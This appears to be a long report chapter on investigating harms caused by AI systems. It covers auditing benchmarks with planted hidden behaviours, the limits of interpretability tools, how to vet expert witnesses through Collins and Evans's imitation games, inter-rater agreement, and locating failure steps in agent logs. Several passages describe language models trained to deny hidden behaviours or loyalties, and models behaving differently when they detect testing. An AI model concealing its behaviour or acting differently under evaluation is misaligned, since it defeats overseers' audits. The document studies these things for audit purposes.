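Automated benchmarks allow many more trials. AuditBench contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models to deny these behaviours, then gave an AI investigator different tools and let it make ten guesses about each model. With ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which had another AI model write many opening passages for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without using the tested model's internals.

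Internal tools helped with some models and not others. On the type of model that was easiest to audit, five internal tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the internal tools made results slightly worse. One model had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The investigator found it in 1 of 16 attempts by chat, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with two of the tools that used no internals.

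These figures may understate what a skilled person could do, because the investigator often ignored or misread useful evidence. They may also overstate it, because the investigator had ten guesses and an expert witness would not. The benchmark also gives a reason to distrust models' confessions. When the investigator could steer models towards honesty, its success rate fell to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have.

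In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested when it is worth examining a model's internals rather than asking the model for its reasons. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to give their true reasons, some learned to give false ones, and some were not trained to explain their decisions. An AI investigator saw ten decisions by each model and tried to predict its other decisions. Guessing would be right about half the time.

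| Model's training in giving reasons | Ten decisions only | With the model's stated reasons | With the best internal tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reasons | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| None | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| False reasons | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |

Asking the model for its reasons worked best when those reasons were true, and did slight harm when they were false. Relevance patching, the best internal tool, estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the decision. It helped in all three groups, but only by about four to six percentage points over the ten decisions alone. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. When a rule used four facts, every method was right only about 60% of the time.

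A planted fault may also be an unrealistic target. *Diff Mining* reports an argument that the narrow training used to plant a fault leaves traces that make a model unusually easy to catch. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore studied mistakes and oddities that nobody had planted. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 was wrong in 26 of 30 attempts about the range of numbers a short program could produce. When the researchers renamed the program's "max" and "min" settings "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the misleading names had caused it.

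The researchers gathered more than a thousand such edits for each of two models and asked AI predictors which ones would change the behaviour. Some predictors saw only the transcript, and others could also use one of three tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders and natural-language descriptions. None of the tools improved the predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they contained an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

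This result seriously weakens the case for explaining an incident by reading activations. If the suspected cause is something in the prompt, an engineer can test it directly by editing the prompt and rerunning it, which takes less work. The study doesn't count against steering, because Karvonen and colleagues limited the predictors to tools that read the model without changing it.

### How internal evidence can mislead

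Two methods can give different accounts of the same decision. In *Pando*, Zhong and colleagues planted a hidden rule in each model, so they knew which facts the model used and could check what each tool's scores reflected. For relevance patching, more than half of the variation in scores came from whether a fact was part of the rule. Scores from the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate states into words, depended mostly on which fact was being scored, whether or not the model used it. One expert could therefore testify that a lending model relied on income, while another, using a different method on the same decision, testified that it relied on postcode. A court would have no planted rule to check against, so it could not tell which expert was right unless somebody changed the income and the postcode and reran the model.

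A method that works on one model may also fail on another. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 19 test models with planted quirks in *How to train your model organism* and found that the logit lens revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge. They also planted biases in medical models, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, and found that an AI investigator's success varied with how the model had been trained. An expert who cites a tool's record on test models should therefore explain why the model in the case resembles them.

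Even when researchers study the right model, some tools examine only an approximation of it. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' study, the second network recovered only 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations from their descriptions. Circuit tracing usually works on a **replacement model**, in which readable features stand in for parts of the real network. If the real model reached its answer through a computation that the replacement leaves out, the diagram can look complete but omit the cause.

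Asking a model why it did something is an unreliable substitute for this research. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether models have special access to their own workings. They trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and trained each on the same kind of data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as it predicted its own. A chatbot's explanation of its own mistake is therefore closer to an outsider's guess than to a witness's testimony. A reasoning trace can help people monitor a model, but it isn't a reliable account of why the model acted either.

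### Deciding whether to call one

Interpretability researchers can help because some causes leave no trace in the logs. The log of the Russian reply did not point to mismatched training examples, and the log of the calculation did not show that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. Karvonen and colleagues partly rebut this argument. They gave two older Claude models a plain description of each behaviour, and the models usually named the right cause within their first three guesses. But somebody still has to find out which guess is right, and in the Russian case the decisive evidence was in the training data.

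Interpretability researchers have more to offer when changing the prompt can't settle the question. Suppose a developer defends a chatbot by saying it passed every safety test, and a dead user's family replies that the model behaved better in tests because it detected that it was being tested. The model's answers can't settle this if they never mention being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found internal signs of such awareness much more often in tests than in ordinary use, even when the model wrote nothing about it. The signs appeared in 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests. Nobody can observe the model's actual state directly, so the researchers could not check their findings against it, but they could confirm that the signs became rarer when they made a test more realistic.

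The main reason for doubt is that nobody knows how often these methods identify the wrong cause of a single past event. Taylor and colleagues state that their ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates. Most of the other experiments tested whether an investigator could find a general tendency in a model, which differs from explaining a single answer. A model with a strong tendency to flatter its users may still have given a particular dangerous answer because of an outdated document.

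Newer methods may still leave the cause of a harmful answer unknown. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes an audit that retrains between 3% and 25% of a model's parameters to bring out a hidden behaviour. The audit distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model they came from. In an incident, such a result would show that the model had a hidden tendency, but not that this tendency produced the harmful answer.

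Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that researchers usually design interpretability methods to explain models in general, not to reconstruct a specific past incident from preserved evidence. Developers still treat the tools as provisional. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report published with the model in February 2026, that it had "experimented with" them in its safety assessment. Behavioural testing has been used in such assessments for longer, but it is also imperfect. In Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent that held hundreds of conversations with each test model found seven of ten planted behaviours.

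On this evidence, an investigator should usually start with the engineer's reruns and call an interpretability researcher if the reruns leave a specific dispute about how the model works, as in the cirrhosis case. The researcher needs the exact version of the model and should write down which result would count against the suspected cause before changing anything inside the model. They should also test the method on similar conversations where the cause is already known, including some where the suspected cause is absent. If the researcher can read activations but can't intervene on the model, the finding may suggest where to look next, but it isn't enough to support the claim that the system caused the answer.

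## Finding out whether a candidate knows the field

When an inquiry needs a neurologist or an interpretability researcher, somebody has to check that the candidate knows the subject. Anyone can look up a neurologist's licence, but there is no licence for interpretability, and a good engineer from another area may be able to talk about it impressively after a month of reading. For more than twenty years, Collins and Evans have studied how people recognise expertise, and they have tested some of their ideas by experiment.

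### Learning a field by talking

In a 2002 paper, Collins and Evans called for a "third wave" of research on science. Sociologists of the second wave had shown how politics and personal ties shape scientific findings, and many wanted the public to take part in technical decisions. Collins and Evans wanted to limit participation to people with relevant knowledge or experience, whether or not they had certificates. This would include the Cumbrian sheep farmers but exclude parents who became sure that the MMR vaccine causes autism because their own child fell ill soon after the injection.

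The limit on who is qualified to judge applies only to the technical part of a decision. A mother whose son died after talking to a chatbot has as much right as any engineer to say what the law should require of chatbots, but that experience doesn't qualify her to explain why the model replied as it did.

The 2002 paper set a low bar for interactional expertise. A sociologist had it if they knew enough to "interact interestingly" with the specialists they were studying and to analyse them. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, explain that they wrote this to persuade other sociologists to take expertise seriously. They now set a much higher bar, and their central claim is that conversation alone can teach someone enough to make good technical judgments. At its strongest, the claim is that such a person could match a practitioner in any test that uses only language. They call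 this a conjecture and accept that it may be wrong.

Collins is their main example. *Experts* (Crease, 2007) describes how Collins, who had not studied physics since school, noticed over lunch with gravitational-wave physicists that he was keeping up with their conversation. He had first interviewed physicists in the field in 1972. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, he went to nearly all of their conferences and workshops and spent more time with them than with other sociologists. He still could not do the physicists' calculations or help build a detector.

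In 2000, Collins was able to argue a technical point with Barry Barish, who directed the LIGO gravitational-wave observatory. Barish told him that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the necessary level, so the 4-kilometre detectors would reach their target just by being longer. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running in the "power-recycled" configuration that the big detectors would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that the new configuration could bring new noise, though he thought hard work would remove it. Collins did not think a good question entitled him to a say in the decision, because Barish had to build the detectors and take responsibility for them.

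In their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, Collins and Evans arranged these ideas in a "periodic table of expertises". One row ranks five levels of knowledge of a specialism. The AI examples here are not from the book.

| Level | Where it comes from | An example about language models |
|---|---|---|
| Beer-mat knowledge | A fact short enough to print on a beer mat | "It predicts the next word" |
| Popular understanding | Magazines and documentaries | Knowing roughly what training is |
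| Primary source knowledge | Research papers | Being able to summarise the main papers on sycophancy |
| Interactional expertise | Long conversation with practitioners | Knowing which of those papers practitioners take seriously |
| Contributory expertise | Doing the work with other practitioners | Training a model to be less sycophantic |

Someone who reads papers without talking to their authors can miss more than they expect. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking gamma-ray bursts to gravitational waves he believed he had detected years before. When Collins asked physicists about it, none of them had read it. They had stopped trusting Weber's results, but an outsider couldn't have learned that from the paper. A self-taught AI expert, however well read, could easily base an opinion on a paper like Weber's.

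### Judging experts without being one

Other entries in the table describe ways to judge experts. These methods matter to an inquiry because the people who choose and question its experts usually can't do the experts' work.

**Local discrimination** means judging experts by what one knows about them or their workplace. People living near the Sellafield nuclear site doubted its spokesmen because the site had not been fully open with them before. In an AI case, a ward clerk might know that the supplier's technician signed off the monthly checks of a sepsis alert without visiting. The clerk can't say whether the alert worked, but can give the investigator a reason to distrust the records.

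**Technical connoisseurship** is the ability to judge work one can't do, as a homeowner can tell whether a tiler has done a good job. A radiologist who has used several detection tools for years may notice that a new one marks too many harmless shadows, without knowing how to build one.

**Downward discrimination** is recognising that someone knows less than you do. Collins and Evans give the example of a protester who said that genetically modified crops would be radioactive because scientists used radioactive markers in developing them. Someone who knows very little science can see the mistake. In language models, "temperature" is a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. A lawyer who knows this can dismiss a witness who blames a strange answer on an overheated data centre, but can't choose between two witnesses who both understand the setting.

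**Referred expertise** is skill carried over from another field. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, describe two kinds. The first is technical, and only works if the newcomer learns the new field's language. *Trading Zones Revisited* (2017) gives the example of astrophysicists who joined the gravitational-wave community and had to learn its physics to be useful there. A statistician from drug trials would similarly need to learn how engineers rerun a model before judging whether they had rerun it often enough. The second is knowledge of how people behave. An experienced manager of scientists knows that those who champion one approach tend to insist that the alternatives can't work. Someone who has investigated air crashes may have heard many manufacturers blame the pilot, and so be wary when a chatbot company blames the user.

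In the 2016 paper, Collins and colleagues also redefined contributory expertise as relative to a "target expertise", meaning all the technical skills a particular problem calls for, which depend on how people pose the problem. Nurses have nothing to contribute to an inquiry that asks only why the sepsis model scored a patient too low, but they are contributory experts if it asks why the patient got no treatment for six hours. Collins and colleagues admit that they still don't know how to classify peer reviewers, who mostly talk and write about other people's work yet plainly contribute to it.

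### The imitation game

Collins and Evans adapted a party game to test whether people can learn a field through conversation. Alan Turing had modeled his test of machine intelligence on the same game. In their version, a judge from a group questions two hidden people, a member of the group and someone pretending to be one. If the judge can't tell which is which, the pretender has at least learned to talk like a member.

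Blind people spend their lives among people who talk about seeing, while few sighted people spend much time among the blind. So blind people should be good at passing as sighted, and sighted people bad at passing as blind. By the same reasoning, colour-blind people should be able to pass as having normal colour vision, and people with perfect pitch, who can name a note without hearing another for comparison, should be able to pass as lacking it. It should be harder for people with normal colour vision to pass as colour-blind, or for people without perfect pitch to pass as having it.

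Slides by Collins for the Cardiff School of Social Sciences give the results as identification ratios:

identification ratio = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all judgments

A ratio of 0 means judges did no better than chance, and 1 means they were always right. If no judge answers "don't know", a ratio of 0.33 means two-thirds of the guesses were right.

| Trait | Pretenders who had lived among the group | Pretenders who had not |
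|---|---|---|
| Colour vision | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Perfect pitch | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Blindness | 0.13 | 0.86 |

All three results fit the prediction, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But the blindness figures rest on few judgments. The 0.86 is a net 12 right out of 14, and the 0.13 is a net 7 out of 56. Individual transcripts could also be hard to judge. In one, the judge asked both players about Hawk-Eye, the camera system that rules on close calls in tennis. Four people later read the answers, and they split evenly on which player they suspected was blind.

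These experiments are better evidence about lifelong immersion than about learning a profession. A 2008 review of the book in American Scientist found it strange to count normal colour vision as an expertise. The tests on Collins himself are more relevant to an inquiry.

### Collins among the physicists

In the first test, reported in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016), a gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions. One was whether a detector could measure a wave that made a ring of particles grow and shrink while staying circular. Collins, who is not a physicist, and a second physicist from the field each answered the questions. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven could not tell which, and two picked Collins as the physicist. The rules helped him by excluding mathematics and personal questions,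 and somebody edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style.

By 2015 he was going to about one meeting a year and suspected that his knowledge had faded. He took a harder version of the test, with eight new questions and several comparison groups. Markers saw the answers in random order and scored each answer from 1 ("does not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics"), so totals could range from 8 to 32.

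| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The specialists rated Collins close to their colleagues and well above the astronomers, who worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists and had attended their seminars. The astronomers scored only slightly higher than the social scientists. An inquiry should expect the same in AI, because a distinguished computer scientist may know little about the kind of system that failed.

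In the last column, social scientists with no connection to the subject gave everyone about the same mark and put Collins slightly above the real physicists. That should worry anyone who hires experts without help.

Collins also found that some of his knowledge was out of date. One question was about what noise a detector avoids by being underground. He was so confident of his answer that he thought the physicists had got it wrong. His answer had been right ten years earlier, but researchers had since found that a different source of noise mattered more. AI methods change much faster, so someone who left a laboratory two years ago could make the same mistake just as confidently.

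Passing such a test is good evidence that a person can follow specialists and notice wrong answers. It doesn't show that the person can do the work, since Collins passed without being able to do a calculation. Most of the evidence that an outsider can learn this much about a profession comes from Collins himself, who had spent about a decade immersed in one field. When he later asked two physicists from other specialities to mark the answers, one did tell him apart, giving the gravitational-wave physicists 25 and Collins 19. Collins was puzzled and wondered whether his style had given him away.

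Failing is even harder to interpret. Some people who do excellent work explain it badly, so an investigator who rejected every inarticulate engineer would lose some of the best. Collins and Evans accept that such people's interactional expertise may stay hidden.

### Judges and social workers

Ann Potter's study is a rare attempt to use the theory in court. In England, a social worker who wants to remove a child from its family must persuade the Family Court that the child has suffered or may suffer significant harm. Judges had long distrusted social workers' evidence and called in psychologists and independent social workers for second opinions. This caused delays, and since 2014 the law has allowed such experts only where they are "necessary". Judges therefore had to decide how far to rely on the original social worker's evidence.

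In *Judging Social Work Expertise in Care Proceedings*, Potter (2019) followed four contested cases in one part of England. She watched the social workers testify, read their written evidence, interviewed the professionals and ran focus groups with judges. The social workers thought they should cite theory and research to look expert. The judges cared less about such citations or years of experience than about a properly structured report, clear reasons for the recommendation, and signs that the social worker had treated the family fairly and with compassion.

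Some judges tested witnesses by conversation. In one case, a judge and a social worker discussed the research on whether to place siblings together. The judge knew enough to keep asking sensible questions and seemed to respond well to the answers. Potter calls this ability technical connoisseurship. Judges pick it up through training and by hearing social workers in every such case. Few judges have heard even one machine-learning engineer, so they would find such a conversation about a model much harder.

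Potter didn't examine whether the judges' assessments were correct, and four cases would be too few to find out. She distinguishes skill with families from skill as a witness, and a social worker could have either without the other. A judge who rewards a clear, well-organised report may be rewarding skill as a witness.

### Objections to the theory

Perlman, in *The Value of Interactional Expertise*, objects that laypeople can't run the test because only someone who already has the expertise can judge the answers. The public therefore has to rely on contributory experts to vouch for interactional ones. The 2015 marks support this objection, and writing better questions wouldn't fix the problem. But an inquiry can have practitioners mark the answers, and can check the markers by including answers from people whose competence nobody disputes. If the markers can't tell these known practitioners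 from outsiders, the investigator should discard the result.

Kathryn Plaisance and Eric Kennedy argued in 2014 that the imitation game sets too high a standard. They wanted to return to the 2002 definition to bring more people with useful experience into science. Collins and Evans reply that they never required anyone to pass the game. They would accept someone who could probably pass under ideal conditions. If someone probably couldn't, they ask what the person would get wrong and whether it matters for the job. They refuse to lower the standard further because anyone with strong views can have an interesting conversation with a scientist. Collins and Evans seem right to me about choosing experts. A nurse or user with useful experience can still give evidence about it without claiming to understand the model.

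People may also mistake fluency for skill. Collins and Evans say that nobody learns to do a job from conversation, but a jury may assume that a witness who talks fluently about a job can also do it. The remedy is to ask for a sample of work whenever the job requires practical skill.

The objection they answer least well, from the American Scientist review, is that the theory doesn't help a juror decide which fields are relevant, which experts to trust or how much interactional expertise is enough. The reviewer adds that it works best when the question clearly belongs to one specialism. In the lawsuits over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness that parents blamed for birth defects, judges had to choose among epidemiology, animal experiments, chemistry and the pooling of earlier studies. AI cases have the same difficulty. The 2016 paper suggests letting specialists decide which fields matter,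 together with social scientists who understand how science works, but someone would then have to pick that panel. Splitting the claim into links, as in the sepsis case, partly solves the problem because each question points to a field, but it doesn't help a juror choose between two equally qualified engineers who disagree.

### Whether chatbots spoil the test

A candidate can now ask a chatbot to write the answers. According to *Who are you?* (2026), judges in an earlier Turing test by Jones and Bergen took GPT-4.5 for a human in 73% of games when its instructions gave it a persona. Passing as a specialist is harder than passing as a person, and Collins has tried it.

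In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), Collins, Grote and colleagues put a version of his question about the growing and shrinking ring to several chatbots and got bland answers with some bizarre suggestions. They also asked the chatbots to write a paper announcing that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10 solar masses. A neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two chatbots pointed this out. None pointed out that LIGO could not have detected such a heavy black hole.

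In their main experiment, the team gave two chatbots ten fringe physics papers each and told them to treat the papers as authoritative. Physicists scored ordinary ChatGPT's answers between 6 and 10 out of 10, and the altered chatbots' answers at or near zero. The team members who weren't physicists could not have told the difference without help.

Collins and colleagues conclude that chatbots lack the judgment about whom to trust that scientists learn from one another face to face. That may explain the mistakes, but an examiner shouldn't rely on a trick question to expose a chatbot, because the main experiment used GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and models have improved a great deal since. It is safer to have candidates answer under supervision, without their own phones or computers. The examiner can also include a current chatbot's answers among those being marked. If the markers mistake them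 for a practitioner's, answers written at home can't show that a candidate knows the field.

### Matching people to tasks

Before testing anyone, the investigator should decide what each person will have to do.

| Task | What the person needs |
|---|---|
| Rerun a model and change one component at a time | Ability to do the work |
| Suppress a feature inside a model and interpret the result | Ability to do the work |
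| Say how quickly a patient can safely stop lamotrigine | Ability to do the work |
| Read an engineer's report and find an unstated assumption | Ability to follow and question |
| Help a lawyer prepare questions for the other side's engineer | Ability to follow and question |
| Check that the engineer and the physician assumed the same "sound system" | Ability to follow and question, in both fields |
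| Calculate a margin of error from the engineer's counts | Statistics, with little knowledge of AI |
| Say whether staff really carried out the checks they signed for | Knowledge of the workplace |

Someone who can only follow and question the work shouldn't give the main opinion on a link in the causal chain. Barish's argument for keeping the decision applies here too, because someone must have done the work and be able to answer for it. But an inquiry also needs people who can ask what Collins asked about the prototype, and the busiest practitioners may be too close to their own methods to ask it.

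### Running a blind test

The procedure below adapts the 2015 test. The numbers of people are a suggestion.

1. Ask a practitioner who will not do any marking to write eight questions about the system and the work in this case. Keep them secret.
2. Recruit three known practitioners and two people from a neighbouring field to answer alongside the candidate.
3. Have everyone type their answers under supervision, with the same time limit.
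4. Remove names, employers and obvious signs of style, then shuffle the answers question by question.
5. Ask four other practitioners, with no stake in the case, to mark each answer from 1 to 4.
6. Check that the markers scored the known practitioners clearly above the neighbours. If they didn't, write better questions or find better markers.
7. Compare the candidate with both groups, and read the low-scoring answers.

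Good questions require the candidate to interpret a situation, because they can memorise definitions. The first four here would suit an engineer in a chatbot case, and the last would suit a physician in the sepsis case.

| Question | What a practitioner would probably say |
|---|---|
| A chatbot gave a dangerous answer in March. You ask it the same thing 50 times today and every answer is safe. What have you learned? | Not much, until you know whether the model, its instructions or its documents have changed. Even if they haven't, the true rate could be about 6%. |
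| The model's weights changed while it talked to this user for three months. How would you recover the old ones? | Who says they changed? Providers don't normally retrain a model during a conversation. The stored memory is a likelier place to look. |
| What kind of evidence about a model do you trust less than you did two years ago? | Something specific, with a reason that other practitioners would recognise. |
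| Which well-known paper or tool do people in your job ignore? | One that the markers ignore too, perhaps for reasons nobody has published. |
| A sepsis alert goes off for a patient who had major surgery this morning. What do you make of it? | Surgery alone can raise the heart rate, temperature and white-cell count, so examine the patient before trusting or dismissing the alert. |

The question about weights contains a false assumption, like the one about the neutron star. A nervous candidate may accept it out of politeness, so the instructions should say that some questions could contain false assumptions.

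Where the candidate lost marks matters more than the total. Someone who scores 4 on logs and document searches but 1 on training could investigate the pharmacy's old dosing sheet, but would be the wrong person to explain why GPT-4o became sycophantic. With eight questions and four markers, a two-point gap between the candidate and the practitioners means little, but an eight-point gap, like the one between the astronomers and the gravitational-wave physicists, is a good reason to look for someone else.

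If the job involves practical work, the candidate should also do a small piece of it, such as finding a fault that a colleague has planted in a test system. This gives a fair chance to engineers who don't explain themselves well.

The full test takes about ten people besides the candidate, which is too many for a small inquiry. A small inquiry can instead have one independent practitioner question the candidate for an hour. Collins and Evans suggest finding out how long the candidate has spent talking with the field's core researchers, and whether the candidate can tell credible publications from the rest without an explanation. An investigator can check the first answer by calling the people the candidate names.

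## Finding out whether a candidate's judgments are accurate

Someone who talks about language models as fluently as the people who build them may still be wrong about what caused an accident. Martire and Edmond (2017), in *Rethinking Expert Opinion Evidence*, argue that performance is the best evidence of expertise. Drawing on more than fifty years of cognitive science research, they reserve "expert" for people who do a specific task measurably better than others. Degrees, job titles and long service may make this skill more likely, but courts tend to treat them as proof of it.

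Until recently, an Australian could become a passport examiner, and remain one, without ever showing any skill at matching a face to a photograph. The psychologist David White and colleagues tested passport officers for *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014) and found that they did no better than students, and that long-serving officers did no better than newer ones.

Forensic psychologists earn respect by building rapport with clients, writing clearly and using standard risk-scoring tools competently, rather than by correctly predicting which offenders will be violent. Simple formulas routinely make that prediction more accurately than they do. So a psychologist whose CV shows expertise in filling in risk scales can still be a poor judge of danger.

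An inquiry therefore has to test the exact claim a candidate makes. Martire and Edmond would distinguish even between comparing fingerprints left in blood and comparing fingerprints left in skin oil. An interpretability researcher may have written famous papers on how models store facts without ever having traced a harmful answer to its cause. An investigator usually needs someone who can tell which component caused a particular failure, which is a different claim from knowing how the models work.

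Some researchers compare professionals with their colleagues and count the best as experts. Others check whether the professionals' answers are correct, which is a stricter standard. The stricter standard is safer for judging AI harm, because the field is so new that the most respected person in it could be wrong about half their cases and still be better than everybody else.

Courts often object that no test reproduces the conditions of the case before them. Martire and Edmond reply that doctors have the same problem. No patient is identical to the people in a drug trial, yet the trial still shows how well the drug tends to work and for whom. Their reply is persuasive as long as the test cases resemble the real one. For AI, that means test cases built on a recent and similar system.

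### When experience teaches

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein conclude that people develop reliable intuition only if their work contains regular cues to what is going on and gives them enough opportunity to learn those cues. The two found that they mostly agreed, even though Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting experts' mistakes and Klein had spent much of his documenting their successes.

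Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could recognise a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, and they then learned from the test whether they were right. A physician in the early twentieth century got misleading feedback. He had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid, and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between. His hunches kept coming true because he was spreading the infection himself.

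A person's confidence in a judgment doesn't show whether it is accurate. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt he could foresee how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the forecasts were almost worthless, but he remained just as confident in the next one. Kahneman and Klein add that a person's skill usually covers only part of a job. Auditors who are good at checking unpaid invoices, for example, may be much worse at noticing fraud.

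For AI harm, the quality of feedback on a judgment depends on which link in the causal chain the judgment concerns. An engineer who reruns a chatbot without a suspect document learns the same day whether the dangerous answers stop. A physician who treats sepsis learns which patients die, but not which of them would have lived with earlier treatment. Nobody learns whether a particular person would have killed himself without a chatbot. Years of practice should therefore improve judgments about how a system behaves much faster than judgments about how it affected a person.

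An expert witness hears a verdict unless the case settles. Martire and Edmond warn that verdicts can mislead forensic scientists, because verdicts also depend on all the other evidence. An investigator should give a record of won trials little weight, since a witness whose side has won ten may have been right each time or may just be persuasive.

### How well experts agree about causes

When nobody knows the true cause, researchers can still measure whether experts agree. Raw agreement can flatter them, since two people who both answer "no" to nearly everything will agree most of the time. **Kappa** corrects for this:

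κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between judges on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people separately marked which of 17 kinds of error occurred in records of AI agents at work. They agreed on 86.8% of decisions, but kappa was only 0.472, a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Those figures imply that they would have agreed on 75% of decisions by chance, which is high because most kinds of error are absent from most records.

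Medicine has studied this problem for longer. In *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Adverse Drug Reactions* (1981), Naranjo and colleagues had two physicians and four pharmacists rate 63 suspected drug reactions as definite, probable, possible or doubtful. When they used only their own judgment, pairs of raters agreed on 38% to 63% of cases, with kappas of 0.21 to 0.40. Weeks later, they rated the same cases using ten questions about matters such as timing and other possible causes. Each answer added or subtracted points, and the total determined the category. Agreement rose to between 83% and 92%, and kappa to between 0.69 and 0.86.

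The scale made the raters consistent, but nobody knew what had caused the 63 reactions. If the scale gives too much weight to timing, everyone who uses it will make the same mistake. A similar scale for chatbots would be easy to write and would probably raise agreement at once, but its users would be no more accurate unless somebody first checked its scoring against cases with known causes.

Judging what better care would have achieved is even harder. In *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001), Hayward and Hofer had 14 trained specialists in internal medicine review 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals. The reviewers rated about 23% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable, but often disagreed about which ones. Reliability for two reviewers was 0.34, on a scale where 1 is perfect. If one reviewer called a death probably preventable, the next was about as likely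 to call it definitely not preventable as to agree.

The reviewers' estimates implied that 6% of the patients would have left hospital alive with the best possible care. When Hayward and Hofer adjusted for variation in the ratings and counted only patients who would have lived another three months with their minds intact, the figure fell to 0.5%. The treatment link in the sepsis case requires the same sort of judgment, so an inquiry that consults only one physician could get a very different answer from another.

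### Finding the step where an agent failed

People have to find an AI agent's error before they can say whether it hurt somebody. Who&When, the first large benchmark for this task, appeared in 2025. It contains failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together, and people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. The best automated methods of the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

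Later methods do better. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on the activations of a language model as it read each log. The network picked the marked step in 45.4% of logs from Who&When's automatically designed systems and 33.3% of logs from its hand-built ones. It reached 91.4% on a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro* (2026). That benchmark has 12,326 failures with a known origin, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error.

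Jin and colleagues reached 91.4% under favorable conditions, so the problem may still be far from solved. They had trained their network on other failures from the same benchmark, and random guessing would have been right about a quarter of the time. The benchmark's runs are also short, averaging 7.5 steps according to *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Zhang, Feng and colleagues collected 1,140 natural failures that averaged 156 steps, and their best method found the marked step in 24.1% of them. With a stronger model, it found the step in 31.5% of a smaller sample.

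People find long records hard too. Zhang and colleagues used 22 computer science graduate students as annotators. When two of them independently marked the same failure, they named the same responsible role 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3%. In 38.1% of pairs, their answers were more than 20 steps apart. If each failure had one correct step, at most one of two students who disagreed could be right, so the students' average accuracy at naming the step could be at most 0.403 + 0.597/2, or about 70%. It could be much lower, since two people can agree on a wrong step.

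#### Whether there is one right step

Experts may disagree because a question has more than one reasonable answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three experts, hired after interviews and tests, each examined the same 289 failures. The experts had between five and more than ten years' experience in AI. Of the steps that at least one expert blamed, only 16.2% were blamed by all three, and 56.1% were blamed by just one. The researchers think many of these answers are reasonable. For instance, one analyst may expect an agent to search the web before writing any code, while another would accept either order.

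That fits the law's view that a harm has many but-for causes. But In and colleagues did not rerun the systems with each blamed step corrected, so some of the "perspectives" may be errors. An investigator can reduce the ambiguity by applying the but-for test to one step at a time.

Narrower questions produce better agreement. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), people sorted failed programming tasks by cause, including whether the task itself was defective, and reached a kappa of 0.929. Three annotators in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reached 0.91 when identifying the critical step in one set of tasks. They had details of how each run had failed and a model's suggested labels, which can lead people to the same answer even when it is wrong.

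#### Checking the answers by rerunning the agent

The nearest thing to an answer key comes from Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They took 47 failed runs by a programming agent and restarted the agent from many points in each run, about 331 times per run. This let them estimate *V*(*t*), the chance that the agent would still succeed if it continued from step *t*. The damage done by a step is the drop in that chance:

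damage at step *t* = *V*(*t* − 1) − *V*(*t*)

In one run, the agent's chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 after a routine file search led it to the wrong part of the program. Nothing visibly went wrong until later, so a reader of the log would probably have blamed a later step.

Four OpenAI models that read the logs did badly. Of the 162 steps they blamed, only 7 were where the agent's chance of success fell most, and about two-thirds showed no measurable drop. Shen and colleagues had also mixed in ten successful runs without saying so, and the two newest models each reported a mistake in eight of them.

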